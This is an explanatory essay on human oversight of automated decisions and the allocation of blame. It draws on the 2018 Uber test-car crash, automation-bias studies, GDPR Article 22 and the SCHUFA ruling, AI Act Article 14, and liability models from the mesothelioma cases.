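*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) discusses a March 2018 crash in which an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with an Uber employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but kept misclassifying her, because nobody had programmed it to recognise a person crossing the road illegally. It warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react.

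The criminal liability fell on the operator, not on Uber. She was partly to blame because she had been looking down for the last six seconds before the crash, allegedly at her phone, and an attentive driver might have braked in time. But the monitoring experiments had shown long before 2018 that people's attention fails when they watch a system that almost always works well, so a company that gives someone this job should expect it. Uber was therefore also at fault, and treating the operator as the only one at fault makes her the crumple zone.

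Public opinion may push in the same direction. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants judged a supervisor more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, when the AI was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. They judged the other people and organisations connected with the AI less harshly when it was supervised. Adding a person to watch a system can therefore shift blame away from everyone else. That person may be blamed even for harm they could not reasonably have prevented, as *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* reports for drivers.

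*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, surveys 41 such policies. Green, whose bail and loan experiments with Yiling Chen found that risk scores changed people's priorities, argues that people can't do the overseeing these policies expect, and that the policies therefore make it easier for governments to justify using faulty algorithms. He would rather have an agency show, before adopting an algorithm, that it should be using one at all and that its form of oversight works, and then submit this evidence to public review.

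### The case for keeping people involved

Some defenders of human oversight reply that it fails because organisations involve people too little or too late. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three arrangements: a person can only let the machine proceed or stop it, makes one real choice at the end, or answers questions throughout. With route-planning software, for example, a driver could accept or reject one route, pick from several, or work out the trip with the software step by step. They favour the last for high-stakes decisions, because each question helps the person understand what the machine is doing and lets them add facts or values that it lacks.

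They acknowledge that this makes responsibility harder to trace. If a loan officer answers 20 questions along the way and the bank wrongly refuses the loan, nobody may be able to tell which answer mattered. If she only approves the machine's recommendation at the end, it is easy to see what she did but much harder to see why the machine made that recommendation.

Their argument is theoretical, and they say they want to prevent harm, not raise average performance. The experiments give it mixed support. Allegheny's hotline staff, who could look into a whole case, resisted faulty scores. But Xu and colleagues' participants answered many questions along the way without improving the final result, because the questions were often the wrong ones.

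A person who can only stop a machine may still be useful, because an operator doesn't need to know the right answer to see that a car is heading for a pedestrian. This kind of oversight works if the danger is visible and there is time to act, but the Uber operator had no useful warning.

Another defence is that somebody has to answer for a machine, since it can't answer for itself. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* describes two philosophers' views. John Danaher argues that a robot may cause an injury but has no beliefs or intentions that would make it a fitting target for blame. Sven Nyholm argues that responsibility belongs to the people who set a machine's goals and who supervise and manage it. Nyholm's argument is persuasive, but it applies to Uber's managers at least as well as to the operator, because the managers set the goals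 and chose how to supervise the car.

Another reason to involve people is that someone who loses a benefit or a loan may want to explain their circumstances to a person who can change the decision. A more accurate system doesn't satisfy this wish, but hearing from people who object takes far less labour than having a person check every case.

### Article 22 and the credit score

European law already gives people a right of this kind. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, people have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand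 human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

One way to avoid the article is to have an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Douer and Meyer pointed out in 2019 that a bank could formally comply this way while its staff contributed almost nothing.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of this question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but refused to say which factors it had used or how it weighted them, because these were trade secrets. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

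The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling relied on a factual finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank couldn't do so because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The lawyer Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the obligation therefore falls on the scoring agency as well as the lender.

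The court's test looks rather like Douer and Meyer's measure, since both concern how far a system's output determines what the person does, but they can give different answers. Suppose 200 of a bank's 1,000 applicants have poor scores, and the bank refuses 198 of them. It considers the other 800 individually and refuses half. On Douer and Meyer's measure, the bank's overall share of responsibility is 84%, because the score is so little help in predicting the decisions on those 800. The court's approach protects the 200 with poor scores better than an average would, because for them the score practically determines the decision.

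The ruling also matters for complementary allocation. If software alone makes one sub-decision, and a bad result on it nearly always settles the case, Article 22 may apply even when a person makes all the others. The organisation would then need one of the exceptions. Whether the article applies doesn't depend on whether the software is more accurate than the person, so an organisation can't avoid it simply by choosing a more accurate system.

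According to the campaign group EDRi (2026), the European Commission has proposed that Article 22 should no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early draft from the member states dropped this change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once the Parliament has agreed its own position. Until a new law passes, the existing article and the SCHUFA ruling apply.

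### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

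Laws rarely name a psychological effect, but awareness is a fairly weak remedy. Students in Skitka's study followed fewer wrong instructions after learning about automation bias, but they missed just as many events that their aid had failed to announce. A supplier could satisfy the wording by putting a warning on the screen. The word "effectively" would set a much stronger requirement if regulators took it to mean that overseers must catch a reasonable share of errors in a test.

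The article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by searching a crowd for a wanted face. Usually at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This fits the evidence that a second checker helps only if both checkers judge independently. The rule doesn't cover a passport gate, which only confirms that a traveller is who they claim to be.

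None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU agreed in May to delay them (Society for Computers & Law, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometrics, employment and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

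### Must people answer for a part they were told to ignore?

Faas and colleagues say that a person is usually morally responsible for an outcome only if their actions contributed to it and they understood the situation well enough. An officer whom the agency has forbidden to interfere with the face match, and who may not even be able to see the result, meets neither condition for that sub-decision, so she shouldn't have to answer for it.

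The officer is still responsible for her own parts of the decision. Suppose an impostor fools the gate, and the officer then believes a story that any competent interviewer would have doubted. Either check could have stopped him, so he got in only because both failed. The gate's failure doesn't make her mistake less serious, nor is she responsible for that failure just because she was the last to see him. If she noticed the edge of a silicone mask and said nothing, she is to blame for that too, whatever her instructions about the match were.

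On the paperwork, she should sign only for the luggage and the interview. If her form says that she has "verified the traveller's identity", she can be blamed for a match that the agency no longer lets her make.

When a sub-decision is shared instead of handed over, the person has agreed to answer for the result, but it is fair to blame her only if she could have done better. Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024): the person must understand the system, have the power to intervene, have enough self-control to act on her own judgment, and have intentions that fit her task. Someone who has 20 seconds per case, or who needs a supervisor's permission to disagree, may fail these conditions through no fault of her own.

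It is also important to judge her by what she knew at the time, not by how the case turned out.

How an organisation assigns blame also affects what people do. Suppose it blames an officer twice as much for an error she makes by overriding the gate as for one she makes by following it. To protect herself, she should override only when she is at least two-thirds sure that the gate is wrong. But if both kinds of error are equally harmful, being more than half sure would be enough to justify overriding. If the organisation instead punishes only errors made by following the gate, she has a reason to override far too often.

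### Who answers for choosing the division?

People at the agency decided that the gate would handle the match, how strict it would be, and what officers could do about its mistakes. They can test the gate and compare it with staff, which an officer at the barrier can't do.

Suppose 1,000 impostors try to enter over several years. Officers like those White and colleagues tested would admit 140 of them, and the gate would admit 50. If their errors are independent, the gate would stop 133 impostors the officers would have admitted, but it would also admit 43 the officers would have stopped. Handing over the match is clearly better if every wrong admission does the same harm. But a person harmed by one of those 43 can truthfully say that the officers would have protected them, and no officer made the mistake.

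Some philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm and nobody seems responsible. The gap is narrower than it looks. The agency may deserve no blame for any of the 43 errors, because it made a reasonable choice on good evidence. But it knew there would be some errors and accepted them on other people's behalf, so it has good reason to investigate them, explain them and compensate the people they harm. If it never tested the gate, or ignored signs that the gate was getting worse, it also deserves blame. The company that built the gate should answer for defects and any false claims about the gate's accuracy.

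Choosing how to divide a decision also means choosing who will bear the consequences of errors. For example, ACC's claims software can't decline a claim, so ACC itself bears the consequences of most of the software's unchecked mistakes.

Courts may still struggle to establish whether the person, the agency or the supplier caused a particular harm. Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Workers had often inhaled asbestos at several jobs, and nobody could tell which employer's fibres had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the worker's exposure while employed by them. Within months, Parliament changed this for mesothelioma. Each responsible employer became liable for the full amount but could recover part of it from the others.

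Parliament's version, full liability, seems the better model for shared decisions because an injured person could claim everything from the agency. The agency and its supplier, who have the records, could argue about their shares afterwards, and the officer would no longer be the easiest person to blame. Under proportional liability, the injured person would have to show how much the officer, the agency and the supplier each contributed, which may be impossible if the decision took 20 exchanges between a person and a machine.
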